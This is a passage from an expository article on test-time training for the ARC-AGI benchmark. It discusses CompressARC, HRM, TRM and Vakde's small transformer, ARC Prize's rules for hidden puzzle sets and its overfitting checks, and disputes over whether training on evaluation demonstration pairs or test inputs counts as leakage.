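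Scores also depend on how much computing an entrant uses. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, varied the amount of training before and during the test for two small networks, resetting them after every puzzle. One was VARC, an image network with 18 million parameters. For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, the smaller test-time budget trained the network on about 15,300 examples (the same three pairs, transformed and repeated), and the larger one on about 300,300. The larger budget gave a higher score in every comparison, with a median gain of 6 points for VARC, though each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. A 400-puzzle test took between 12 and 18 GPU-hours with the smaller budget and more than 190 with the larger one. Two entrants who train on the same demonstration pairs can therefore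 get different scores because one trained ten times as long.

### CompressARC: no training before the puzzle

All of Akyürek and colleagues' models had been trained on a great deal of text and many artificial puzzles before the test, so a sceptic can say that test-time training only brought out what they had already learned. That objection doesn't apply to Liao and Gu's CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to answer, with the solution removed.

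Liao and Gu's method looks for a short description of the puzzle, in the form of a computer program that takes no input and prints every grid, including one for the missing output. A program that stored every cell separately would be long, and nothing would determine what it printed for the missing grid. A program that stored the input grids and the rule would be shorter, and it would produce the missing grid by applying the rule to the test input. Liao and Gu assume, as a form of Occam's razor, that the shortest program usually produces the correct grid.

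Nobody can search through all possible programs, so CompressARC uses a network and gradient descent instead. It draws some random numbers $z$ from a normal distribution with adjustable mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. The network, with weights $\theta$, turns $z$ into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid. Training then lowers this loss:

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) \;-\; \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known cells}} \log p_\theta(c \mid z)$$

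The sum is the number of bits needed to correct the network's guesses. If the network gives each of the ten colours the same probability in every cell of a 10-by-10 grid, each cell takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits and the grid takes 332. If it gives the right colour a probability of 99% in every cell, the whole grid takes about 1.5 bits.

The network could achieve that by having $z$ spell out the entire puzzle, but the KL term penalizes this. It measures how far the distribution of $z$ has moved from random noise, so it is zero for pure noise and grows with each detail stored in $z$. The formula doesn't count the weights, but Liao and Gu built the network to treat all colours, rotations and reflections alike. The information that a puzzle uses red rather than blue, or points left rather than right, therefore has to come through $z$, where it adds bits to the KL term. The solution with the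 smallest penalty uses the weights for regularities that hold across the grids and $z$ for whatever remains.

CompressARC trains on the known cells, which are those of the demonstration pairs $S_j$ and the test input $x_j$. This is slightly more than Akyürek and colleagues used for their weight updates, but all of it comes from the puzzle itself. The loss excludes the cells of the missing grid. After 2,000 steps, which take about 20 minutes, the program reads its answer from the network's output for those cells.

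CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard type of image network, on each puzzle's demonstration pairs alone, and it solved 3 of 400 puzzles (0.75%). Training on the puzzle is clearly not enough without a suitable network. CompressARC's network was not trained on any other puzzle, but Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to decide which operations to build into it, such as shifting a pattern by one cell.

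VARC has since done better under almost the same restriction. In Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's tests, it scored 35.5% with no pretraining and 40.0% with its best pretraining, so most of its score came from the few examples in each puzzle.

### Who may see the hidden puzzles

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation in 2024. It runs a yearly contest and a leaderboard. The benchmark now has three versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles in the same format, while ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

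ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the puzzles into three sets by who can see them. Anyone can download the public evaluation set, including companies collecting training data. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to commercial models over the internet, under agreements that the providers won't keep it, and admits that some of the puzzles may leak over time. It keeps the private set for the contest's final ranking and gives very few people access. In ARC-AGI-2, each set has 120 puzzles.

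Contest entrants submit a program, which Kaggle runs on its own machines without internet access, so the program cannot send the puzzles out or call a larger model. In 2026, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a program had at most 12 hours on four L4 graphics processors for the semi-private and private puzzles together. Divided equally, that is 12 minutes of one processor for each of the 240 puzzles. This limits test-time training, and CompressARC's 20 minutes per puzzle would probably not fit.

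While the contest is open, entrants see only their semi-private scores. The final ranking uses the private set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. This guards against information leaking through repeated scoring, because fitting a program to the visible scores doesn't help on puzzles whose scores stay hidden.

The leaderboard has looser rules. An open-source system submitted for a verified score may use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on the run, again within 12 hours. Pretraining compute is unlimited. ARC Prize thus restricts the test run but almost none of the preparation for it. A proposal to ban pretraining on ARC would close that gap.

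It does check the result of that preparation. ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are close enough:

| Version | Largest permitted difference | How the sets compare |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public puzzles are easier |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Nearly equal difficulty |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Public games are harder |

Comparing scores on the public and semi-private puzzles should catch a system that has memorised the public ones, because it will do much worse on the semi-private ones. The comparison does not detect per-item adaptation, since the model trains on each puzzle's demonstration pairs in both sets.

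The check is also rather imprecise, because 3 points on a set of 120 puzzles is fewer than four puzzles. If both sets were drawn at random from one large pool, a system that could solve half the pool would fail the check by chance nearly two-thirds of the time. Matching the difficulty of the sets should reduce such failures, but some legitimate systems will still fail.

An earlier version of this rule applied to the system of Akyürek and colleagues. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues say they consider a score overfit if the public and semi-private results differ by more than 10 points. Their leaderboard still lists Akyürek's ensemble second, with 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private one, a gap of about 15 points. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles may be of a different kind. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings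 on 80 of the public puzzles and that the public set may have been in Llama's original training data. Two program-writing systems on the same leaderboard had gaps of only 5 points and 1 point, so a difference between the puzzle sets is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The tuning and the possible earlier exposure would both be faults in the system's preparation, and neither involves the training on each puzzle.

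### Who is the test taker?

According to the policy's section on data security, a core design principle of ARC-AGI is that "the test taker must ..."

If the test taker is the system's designer, then the designer must not see the hidden puzzles, since they could write the puzzles' rules into the program or generate similar puzzles to train on. Under the same assumption, the submitted system may use the hidden puzzles in any way the time limit allows, including training on all of them before answering any, as two small networks called HRM and TRM do.

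If the test taker is the system itself, per-item adaptation is still acceptable, because the model receives no data from a puzzle until it has to solve it. Joint adaptation is harder to defend, because the weights have already been trained on material from the whole test when the model gives its first answer. A strict reader could also object to a model trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial ARC puzzles, because that training prepares it for this particular type of test.

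The wording suggests that the sentence applies to the AI system, because the policy elsewhere promises the same procedure for all "test-takers (whether AI or human)", which cannot mean the engineers. However, the measures listed after the sentence (private data, confidentiality agreements and limited access) all restrict people and companies. On Kaggle, a single run receives all 240 hidden puzzles, and the policy does not require a program to finish one puzzle before it reads the next.

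Chollet's 2019 definition places a condition on both the designer and the system, since it refers to problems for which a system was "neither explicitly designed nor trained". *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) says ARC is meant to move from "system-centric" to "developer-aware" generalisation. System-centric generalisation requires a problem to be new to the system, and developer-aware generalisation requires it to be new to the developers too. On that view, the puzzles must be kept from both. In practice, ARC Prize enforces only the restriction on designers, and only for the hidden sets. Akyürek and colleagues and Liao and Gu obtained their main results on the public set, whose puzzles they were free to look at.

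### The contest record

Test-time training won the contest in both 2024 and 2025. MindsAI, which had been training on each puzzle since 2023, had the highest 2024 score on ARC-AGI-1's private set, 55.5%, but it chose not to publish its code and so could not win a prize. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on transformed copies of each puzzle's demonstration pairs, and preferred answers that stayed the same when they transformed the puzzle. Two entries tied behind them at 40%, one of which used brute-force search through simple programs. According to Chollet and colleagues, no language model that predicted the grids directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%.

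The contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and scores fell. The team NVARC won with 24.03%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. It improved the ARChitects' 2024 method mainly by generating much more artificial training data. ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC's entry as an ensemble that also included parts based on TRM. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

A year later the benchmark was nearly solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of December 4, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and four teams passed the organisers' goal of 85%. Much smaller systems had also improved. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above NVARC's winning score.

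By then, test-time training was no longer the only way to do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard by having several copies of an open language model write programs, test them and revise the results. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 75.56%, the system saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files and consults them later, without training any weights during the test. This is also learning from the test, but a rule against weight updates wouldn't prohibit it.

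Commercial models have scored even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and at 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On both versions, ARC Prize gives the model the puzzle, including its demonstration pairs, in the prompt, and the model returns a grid without using tools.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on what a model may keep from one move to the next. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard set-up, which lets a model carry its own notes forward. It scored 100% with OpenAI software that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard set-up, at 81.2%. ARC Prize reports the two conditions separately.

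High scores from frozen models may also reflect preparation before the test. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Those are the correct ARC colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material, and that public and private puzzles might be similar enough for this to help on both. It could not tell how much the material helped or whether the developers had intended it to. If ARC Prize is right, checking that public and semi-private scores agree offers little protection, because this kind of preparation would raise both.

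## HRM and TRM: training on every evaluation puzzle before answering any

Akyürek and colleagues started afresh with each ARC puzzle, and so did Liao and Gu. Two small networks published in 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), instead train on the demonstration pairs of all the evaluation puzzles together before answering any of them. In the terms used so far, this is joint adaptation.

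Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described HRM, a network of 27 million parameters with two coupled parts, one updating slowly and the other quickly. They compared this design to the brain and reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. A few months later Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, called TRM. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 5.0%. All the HRM and TRM scores are for the public evaluation puzzles. They are low by the standards of late 2026, but at the time they were higher than those of DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters.

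### A vector in place of the worked examples

For ARC-AGI-1, both networks train on 960 puzzles: the 400 public training puzzles, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 public evaluation puzzles they will be graded on. The training data includes the test answers for the first two groups, but only the demonstration pairs for the evaluation puzzles. A program then makes about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, flipping, recolouring and shifting the grids.

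Unlike the systems in the last section, HRM and TRM never receive a puzzle's demonstration pairs together. Each pair becomes a separate training example, with one input grid and one expected output grid. The input grid alone doesn't determine the output, because the same grid needs one output if the rule is "move everything right" and another if the rule is "recolour the largest object". Every variant of every puzzle therefore has an identifier that points to a row in a table of vectors, and the network receives that vector along with the input grid. In TRM each vector has 512 numbers.

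The vectors start out meaningless, and gradient descent adjusts them along with the network's weights. If $e_j$ is the vector for puzzle $j$ (counting each variant as a puzzle), $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\ell$ measures the error in the predicted grid, then training on the evaluation puzzles lowers

$$\sum_{j}\;\sum_{(a,b)\,\in\,S_j} \ell\big(f(a, e_j;\theta),\; b\big)$$

by changing $\theta$ and all of the $e_j$ at once. The network's answer to the test input is then

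$$\hat{y}_j = f(x_j, e_j; \theta).$$

The network no longer receives the demonstration pairs $S_j$ when it answers. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to shift every object one cell to the right. In training, the network gets three grids with the vector $e_j$, and its loss falls only if it shifts the objects in all three. At the test, it gets a new grid and the same vector. If it shifts the objects again, gradient descent must have stored the rule, partly in $e_j$ and partly in $\theta$. The network repeats this for the variants of the test input, and a vote picks the two answers to submit, as in Akyürek and colleagues' method.

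| System | Test material the weights learn from before answering puzzle $j$ | What the system receives when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | none | $S_j$ and $x_j$ |
| Akyürek and colleagues | $S_j$ | $S_j$ and $x_j$ |
| CompressARC | $S_j$ and $x_j$ | its own trained vectors |
| HRM and TRM | $S_1, \dots, S_n$ | $x_j$ and the vector $e_j$ |

The demonstration pairs could instead go in the input, as with a language model. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had tried this in earlier versions. It worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but the vectors did significantly better on ARC itself, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison.

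Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM's performance depends on the vector. They ran the trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had published for checking the model's score. It solved 40% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with the right identifiers, but none when every puzzle had the same blank identifier or when the identifiers were random.

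That experiment shows where TRM stores the rule, but not whether it learned the rule in an interesting way. A person given the test grid without the worked examples would also score about zero, as would a language model with the examples deleted from its prompt.

HRM and TRM can learn some tasks without training on the test puzzles, as they do with Sudoku. TRM trained on 1,000 Sudokus and solved 87.4% of 423,000 others. All Sudokus have the same rules, so one shared vector is enough. Each ARC puzzle has a new rule, and a network that can't read the puzzle's examples has to be trained on those examples.

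### Puzzles that have no identifier yet

HRM and TRM need further training before they can answer a puzzle that was not in the training pool, because such a puzzle has no row in their table of puzzle embeddings. A language model, by contrast, can attempt a new ARC puzzle within minutes of its publication.

Either network can still run on a hidden test set if it trains after the puzzles arrive. The program reads the hidden puzzles, creates a vector for each variant, trains on the demonstration pairs and then predicts. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis from August 2025, describes such a run on the semi-private puzzles. The 100 puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50, which is expensive for a network of this size because the cost includes training. The 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 took 12 hours and 35 minutes, slightly over ARC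 Prize's limit of 12 hours. ARC Prize accepted the run because it had added about 50 minutes of optional checkpoints.

TRM's normal training takes about 48 hours on four H100 processors. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, calculates that the Kaggle contest allowed only about one thirty-second of that computation. Training from scratch within that limit would have scored close to zero, so McGovern trained TRM on 1,280 public puzzles beforehand and used the contest hours to continue training on the hidden puzzles' demonstration pairs. The vectors for the hidden puzzles started at the average of those for the public puzzles. After 12,500 further gradient steps, compared with about 750,000 in the original training, the network scored 6.67% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The exact figure means little, because the same starting network scored anywhere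 between 3.33% and 6.67% with minor changes to the procedure.

One of McGovern's side experiments gives more evidence about where the rule is stored. McGovern froze the shared network and trained only the new vectors on public puzzles. This should have been enough if the network had already learned general skills for grids, because each vector would only have had to select the right ones. The score was near zero, so the shared weights had to change too. Training on one puzzle therefore alters the weights the network uses for all the others.

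*How to Train Your HRM* assumes this training is necessary, because each task involves a new transformation. It studies how to divide the training into three stages: training offline on public puzzles, fine-tuning on the evaluation puzzles together, and "overfitting" a separate copy of the model to each one, which brings back per-item adaptation.

### ARC Prize's analysis of HRM

HRM drew over 4 million views on X in the summer of 2025, by ARC Prize's count, and ARC Prize decided to go beyond its usual check of the score. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at Chollet and Knoop's company Ndea, led the work.

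HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first result impressive for such a small model and the second no meaningful progress. It gives HRM's public score on ARC-AGI-1 as 41%, 9 points above the semi-private score. ARC Prize considered some gap normal because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, though it put this one on the high side. It said that a model overfit to the public puzzles might have dropped to 10% or less. The comparison is good evidence that HRM had no hidden access to the public answers, but, as with per-item adaptation, it can't detect training on the demonstration pairs.

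Schürholt then took the system apart to see which pieces mattered.

The HRM paper's main idea was its hierarchy of slow and fast modules. Schürholt replaced them with an ordinary transformer of the same size, about 27 million parameters, and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The hierarchy may not explain even that gap, because HRM used more compute.

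In its outer loop, HRM produces a draft answer, feeds its internal state back in and tries again, up to 16 times. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the one-pass score. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues later found much the same in TRM, which scored 38.25% after its first step of recursion and 40.5% after its last.

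HRM trained on 1,000 variants of each puzzle, but it scored nearly as well with 300 and came within 4% of its best score with 30.

The most relevant experiment removed the 400 training puzzles and the 160 from ConceptARC, which included every puzzle that came with its test answer. Trained only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles, HRM still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full pool.

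ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". The phrase unfortunately sounds as if the network had memorised the answers. ARC Prize explains more clearly elsewhere in the analysis that gradient descent on a puzzle's demonstration pairs writes a program for that puzzle into the weights, and the network then runs the program on the test input. On this account, HRM is similar to CompressARC.

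The 31% score doesn't fully settle how close the relationship is, because HRM still trained on the 400 evaluation puzzles together, so each could benefit from the other 399. A stricter test would train a separate HRM on each puzzle. ARC Prize didn't have time to do this, but guessed that the score would fall to about the 21% it gives for CompressARC. If so, training on the puzzles together would add about 10 points. McGovern's informal comparison of training TRM on 1, 8 and 120 puzzles at a time suggests a smaller benefit. It seemed possible to reach similar accuracy in each case, and the main advantage of training on puzzles together was that it took less computing. With only a guess about HRM and an informal result for TRM, it remains unclear how much either gains from training on the other puzzles in the test.

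### The objection from page 12

None of this was obvious to the paper's first readers. In the comments on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant was "expecting a gotcha" because the model had so few parameters, only 27 million. Another had read the code and noticed that the network received only a test grid and a puzzle vector. A vector for an evaluation puzzle could be obtained only by training on that puzzle.

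The paper did disclose this on page 12, in a sentence that was easy to misread. Wang and colleagues wrote that they started with all input-output "example pairs" in the training and evaluation sets. Some readers took this to include the test answers. Others pointed out that ARC uses "training" for both a set of puzzles and the solved examples inside each puzzle, and that "example pairs" meant the solved examples. The current version removes the ambiguity by listing the demonstration pairs and test inputs of the evaluation set and adding that the test labels were withheld.

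Once that was clear, hardly anyone accused Wang and colleagues of cheating. The reader who had found the pooling in the code said it wasn't foul play. Critics said instead that the result was less impressive than it looked, for several reasons. Unlike the language models it was compared with, HRM had not had to learn each rule from a few examples in its input. It had trained on the harder evaluation puzzles as well as the easier training ones, so its score was not evidence that it could go from easy puzzles to hard ones. And CompressARC had already reached 20% by training on a single puzzle at a time. A LessWrong commenter, galen 1, argued that the paper had set "the wrong reference class", which made the improvement look larger, and that the ARC result owed more to data augmentation and gradient descent than to the architecture. ARC Prize's experiments later supported much of the second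 point.

Wang and colleagues emphasised that HRM used no pretraining and only about 1,000 training examples. For Sudoku, these are 1,000 puzzles that are not in the test, but for ARC they are roughly 1,000 puzzles that include the 400 in the test, and each puzzle has several solved pairs and up to 1,000 variants. Describing both as "1,000 examples" encouraged readers to think that HRM had learned to solve new ARC puzzles in general, which it can't do.

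The dispute arises partly because a public test set has no clear starting point. With a hidden set, it is clear when the test begins, and any training after that is test-time training. The public puzzles have been on the internet for years, so Wang and colleagues could describe as ordinary training what ARC Prize calls training at test time.

The defence is that HRM used nothing ARC withholds. ARC Prize said that the procedure "does not imply any data leakage", because the model never trains on the test pairs of the evaluation puzzles. Roye-Azar and colleagues likewise write that TRM's dependence on identifiers is not label leakage in the usual sense. ARC supplies the demonstration pairs so that a solver can learn from them, and o3-mini-high had the same pairs for each puzzle in its prompt. o3-mini-high also had an enormous amount of earlier training, which could well have included the public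 ARC puzzles. Each side therefore had an advantage over the other, and it is hard to say whose was greater.

A simpler flaw in the comparison got less attention. The language models' scores came from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses semi-private puzzles, while HRM's 40.3% was for the public ones. HRM's advertised lead disappeared on the semi-private puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 against o3-mini-high's 34.5%, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 against 3%. The ARC-AGI-1 set has only 100 puzzles, so the 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

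Wang and colleagues also made one comparison in which the training was fair: they trained a plain transformer on the same pool in the same way as HRM. It scored 21%, about half of HRM's result, but it lacked HRM's outer loop. When Schürholt added the loop to a transformer, most of the difference disappeared.

ARC Prize later embraced the approach. TRM won the $50,000 first prize for papers in its 2025 contest, and Chollet and colleagues class HRM, TRM and CompressARC together as methods that start from scratch on a specific task, using only examples of that task. This description fits CompressARC exactly but HRM and TRM only loosely, since they train on hundreds of other puzzles at the same time, and HRM lost 10 points when Schürholt removed the non-evaluation puzzles. Some later work describes the procedure more carefully, and a similar description in the HRM paper would have prevented most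 of the argument. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) follows the same procedure and calls it a "transductive protocol". It states that demonstration pairs from the evaluation puzzles are in the training data, and explains that the puzzle vector is the only channel from those pairs to the test input.

### Seven million parameters or five hundred million

Much of TRM's appeal was its small size. Jolicoeur-Martineau wrote that it beat most language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters. The Decoder's *Tiny AI model outperforms o3‑mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro* contrasted its "just seven million parameters" with the billions in even small language models. ARC Prize repeated the figure when it announced the prize.

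The 7 million are the weights of the shared network. They leave out the table of puzzle vectors, which gradient descent also trains. McGovern works out its size for 1,000 puzzles with 1,000 variants each:

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 512 = 512 \text{ million}$$

By that count the shared network is little more than 1% of the whole, and McGovern calls TRM "more a 500M+ parameter model than a 7M parameter model". Counting 519 million parameters instead of 7 million raises TRM's size from about 0.001% to about 0.08% of DeepSeek R1's 671 billion. That is still very small, but it is no longer below the 0.01% given in the abstract. HRM's count of 27 million parameters needs the same correction, because HRM also keeps a vector for every variant.

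There is a case for the smaller parameter count, which excludes the table. To answer one variant of one puzzle, TRM uses only the shared network and a single vector of 512 numbers from the table. The vectors also serve the same purpose as worked examples in a language model's prompt, and prompts aren't counted as parameters. But a prompt contains only what the puzzle's author wrote, while the table holds the results of days of training. The table also gives each puzzle about 512,000 trained numbers of its own across its variants, nearly seven times as many as CompressARC has in its entire network.

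The full-size table also seems to help. McGovern tried giving all the variants of a puzzle one vector, with a separate code for the rotation or recolouring. This cut the table to about half a million numbers, but the network did worse. It isn't clear why, because in the full-size table the vectors for two variants of the same puzzle were about as dissimilar as those for two different puzzles. Gradient descent had apparently not encoded the relationship between variants in those vectors.

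In *Memorization?*, posted on GitHub, Likara789 cited the missing parameters and TRM's collapse under wrong identifiers, and asked how TRM differs from "a learned lookup table". TRM differs from a table of stored answers because it gets 40% or more of the test outputs right, although none of them were in its training data. Roye-Azar and colleagues offer a better comparison as a hypothesis, in which the vector is a key that retrieves a stored program and the shared network is the interpreter that runs it. McGovern's failed attempt to train the vectors alone complicates this comparison, because a finished interpreter should have been able to run a new program without further training.

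## A transformer trained from scratch on ARC for 67 cents, and the charge of cheating

In December 2025 Mithil Vakde, then a newcomer to machine learning, trained a small transformer on ARC in two hours for about $2. Like HRM and TRM, it learned from all the evaluation puzzles before answering any. Unlike them, it also learned to predict the test inputs. A long argument followed on X about whether this was cheating. In 2026 Vakde published a cheaper and better model that no longer trains on test inputs, and he listed the criticisms and replied to each.

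### Why train on the questions?

Vakde had explained the idea a month earlier in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*. Like CompressARC, it starts from the assumption that a good solver can describe a puzzle briefly. A full-size ARC grid takes about 3,000 bits to write out cell by cell. A solver that only learns to turn inputs into outputs can replace the output grids with a short rule, but it still has to copy every input grid in full. The input grids also have patterns, such as the same kinds of object on the same background, and having to predict the grids would force a solver to learn those patterns.

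According to this argument, most solvers neglected the input grids of the demonstration pairs, the test inputs, and whatever the hidden puzzles have in common. CompressARC used both kinds of input grid but handled each puzzle separately.

Vakde also gave a reason from personal experience in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, the post that announced the December model. After solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by hand for three hours, Vakde noticed a habit of forming a hypothesis from the demonstration pairs and then correcting it on seeing the test input. For instance, if the test grid shows the pattern rotated by 90 degrees, a rule that works in only one direction must be wrong. A person who makes that correction has learned from the test input $x_j$, so Vakde wanted the model to learn from it too.

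### The December model and the 2026 model

The December model is an ordinary transformer with 4 layers and 28 million parameters. It treats a pair of grids as one sequence of symbols: the input grid, a separator, then the output grid. It learns to predict each symbol from the earlier ones, much as a language model does with text. Each cell's position has three coordinates (row, column and which grid), so an output cell lines up with the input cell in the same place.

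Each puzzle also has a trained vector $e_j$, as in HRM and TRM, but here all rotated and recoloured variants of a puzzle share it. The model answers as those two networks do, except that it predicts the output grid one cell at a time.

For the evaluation puzzles, the December model's training lowers the loss

$$L_{2025} = -\sum_j \Big[ \log p_\theta(x_j \mid e_j) + \sum_{(a,b)\in S_j} \big( \log p_\theta(a \mid e_j) + \log p_\theta(b \mid a, e_j) \big) \Big]$$

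where $a$ and $b$ are the input and output grids of a demonstration pair. The 2026 model keeps only the term for the demonstration outputs:

$$L_{2026} = -\sum_j \sum_{(a,b)\in S_j} \log p_\theta(b \mid a, e_j)$$

The model still receives the demonstration inputs, because it needs them to predict the outputs, but it is not trained to predict the inputs themselves. The test inputs $x_j$ are not used in training.

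| | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set | 27.5% | 44% |
| Cost of training and answering | about $2 | $0.67 |
| Time and hardware | 2 hours, one A100 (a data-centre GPU) | 1.5 hours, one RTX 5090 (a consumer GPU) |
| Layers | 4 | 8 |
| Evaluation material that the weights learn from | $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ | $S_1, \dots, S_n$ |

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde credits most of the improvement to the extra layers, more modern components and more varied training data. The new model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

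People still confuse the two models. When the 2026 post reached the forum Hacker News in September, one commenter told newcomers that the model trains on the test questions without their answers. That was true of the December model but not of the one under discussion.

Vakde's result is more unusual for its low cost than for its use of a plain transformer. Others were working towards similar results at about the same time, though Vakde wondered why nobody else had found that a plain transformer could do this. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another, and also trains a standard transformer from scratch. *arc tiny transformer models*, a set of models released on Hugging Face, includes one with 50 million parameters that scores 47.75% on the same 400 puzzles after test-time training.

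### How much came from the other puzzles

Vakde ran the 2026 model again with one thing changed at a time:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Train on input grids again | about 40% |
| Remove the puzzle vectors | 24% |
| Replace the three-coordinate positions with a single running count | 24% |
| Train on each puzzle separately | 20% |

The bottom row matters most for the dispute. When the model could learn only from a puzzle's own demonstration pairs $S_j$, it lost 24 of its 44 points. More than half of the score therefore depended on training on many puzzles together. (An unfinished draft of the post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, gives 24% for separate training, which would make the loss 20 points.)

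The 24 points can't all be attributed to joint adaptation, though, because the other puzzles included the public training puzzles, which anyone may study in advance, as well as the other evaluation puzzles. To separate their effects, Vakde would have to train on the training puzzles plus a single evaluation puzzle, and repeat this for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles. At 67 cents a run, that would cost about $270. The score would presumably fall between 20% and 44%.

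HRM gives a rough idea of how much training on the other test items adds to a score. It lost 10 points when Schürholt removed the puzzles that were not in the evaluation set, and ARC Prize guessed that it would lose about 10 more if it trained on each evaluation puzzle alone. If Vakde's model behaves similarly, the other test items contribute about 10 points. This is a guess based partly on ARC Prize's guess, but critics and defenders should be arguing about the size of that contribution.

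A plain transformer scored 20% when trained on one puzzle at a time, even though Vakde had chosen its size and settings for joint training. CompressARC, which also trained on one puzzle at a time, got the same score with a network built specially for ARC.

Vakde's model, trained without puzzle vectors from the start, probably scored 24% because it learned to recognise many puzzles by their looks. If all the grids in a puzzle contain red squares on a black background, a new grid of that kind is a good clue to which rule applies. TRM solved nothing when Roye-Azar and colleagues blanked its puzzle identifiers, but it had already learned to rely on them.

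### Labels and leaks

Vakde replies to the charge of "training on test" by saying that the phrase means training on the test outputs, and that the model never received them. Neither of the two models did, and a sceptic can check this by deleting the answers from the data before running the public code.

The public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 overlap, which gives test answers a less obvious way into the training data. In December, Vakde warned others not to mix the two when reporting a score on the public set. The 2026 model does use ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and any that also appear in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set could have brought their test answers with them. Vakde's list of changes includes a filter for puzzles from other datasets and the removal of all test pairs from the training data. Either precaution should have kept the answers out, though a mistake here would damage the result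 far more than anything in the test-time training itself.

Some critics accepted that the model wasn't given the test answers but objected to its training on the test inputs. In a note attached to the December announcement on X, readers called this leakage. Vakde answers that ARC is a meta-learning benchmark, which gives every solver the test inputs, so a solver may as well learn from them. Vakde calls refusing to do so a "dogma" that makes no sense if the aim is to build systems that keep learning.

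Every solver receives $x_j$ when it has to answer puzzle $j$, so learning from that grid gives it no extra information. The December model also learned from the test inputs of the other 399 puzzles, which a model working through the puzzles one by one would not have. That could have been an advantage, but it doesn't seem to have been one, since the score was about 40% with input training and 44% without. The 4-point difference may be chance. Vakde found that several runs together solved 55% of the puzzles, so individual runs must differ quite a lot in which puzzles they get right.

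That result rules out the leak as an explanation for the 44%, but it also counts against Vakde's theory. "Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today" predicted that every solver would improve once it trained on the neglected grids, and the solver built on that theory did not improve. Vakde had already added a note to the December post saying that its claims for input training were too confident, and now says only that such training may help in other settings.

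### The policy and the other 399 puzzles

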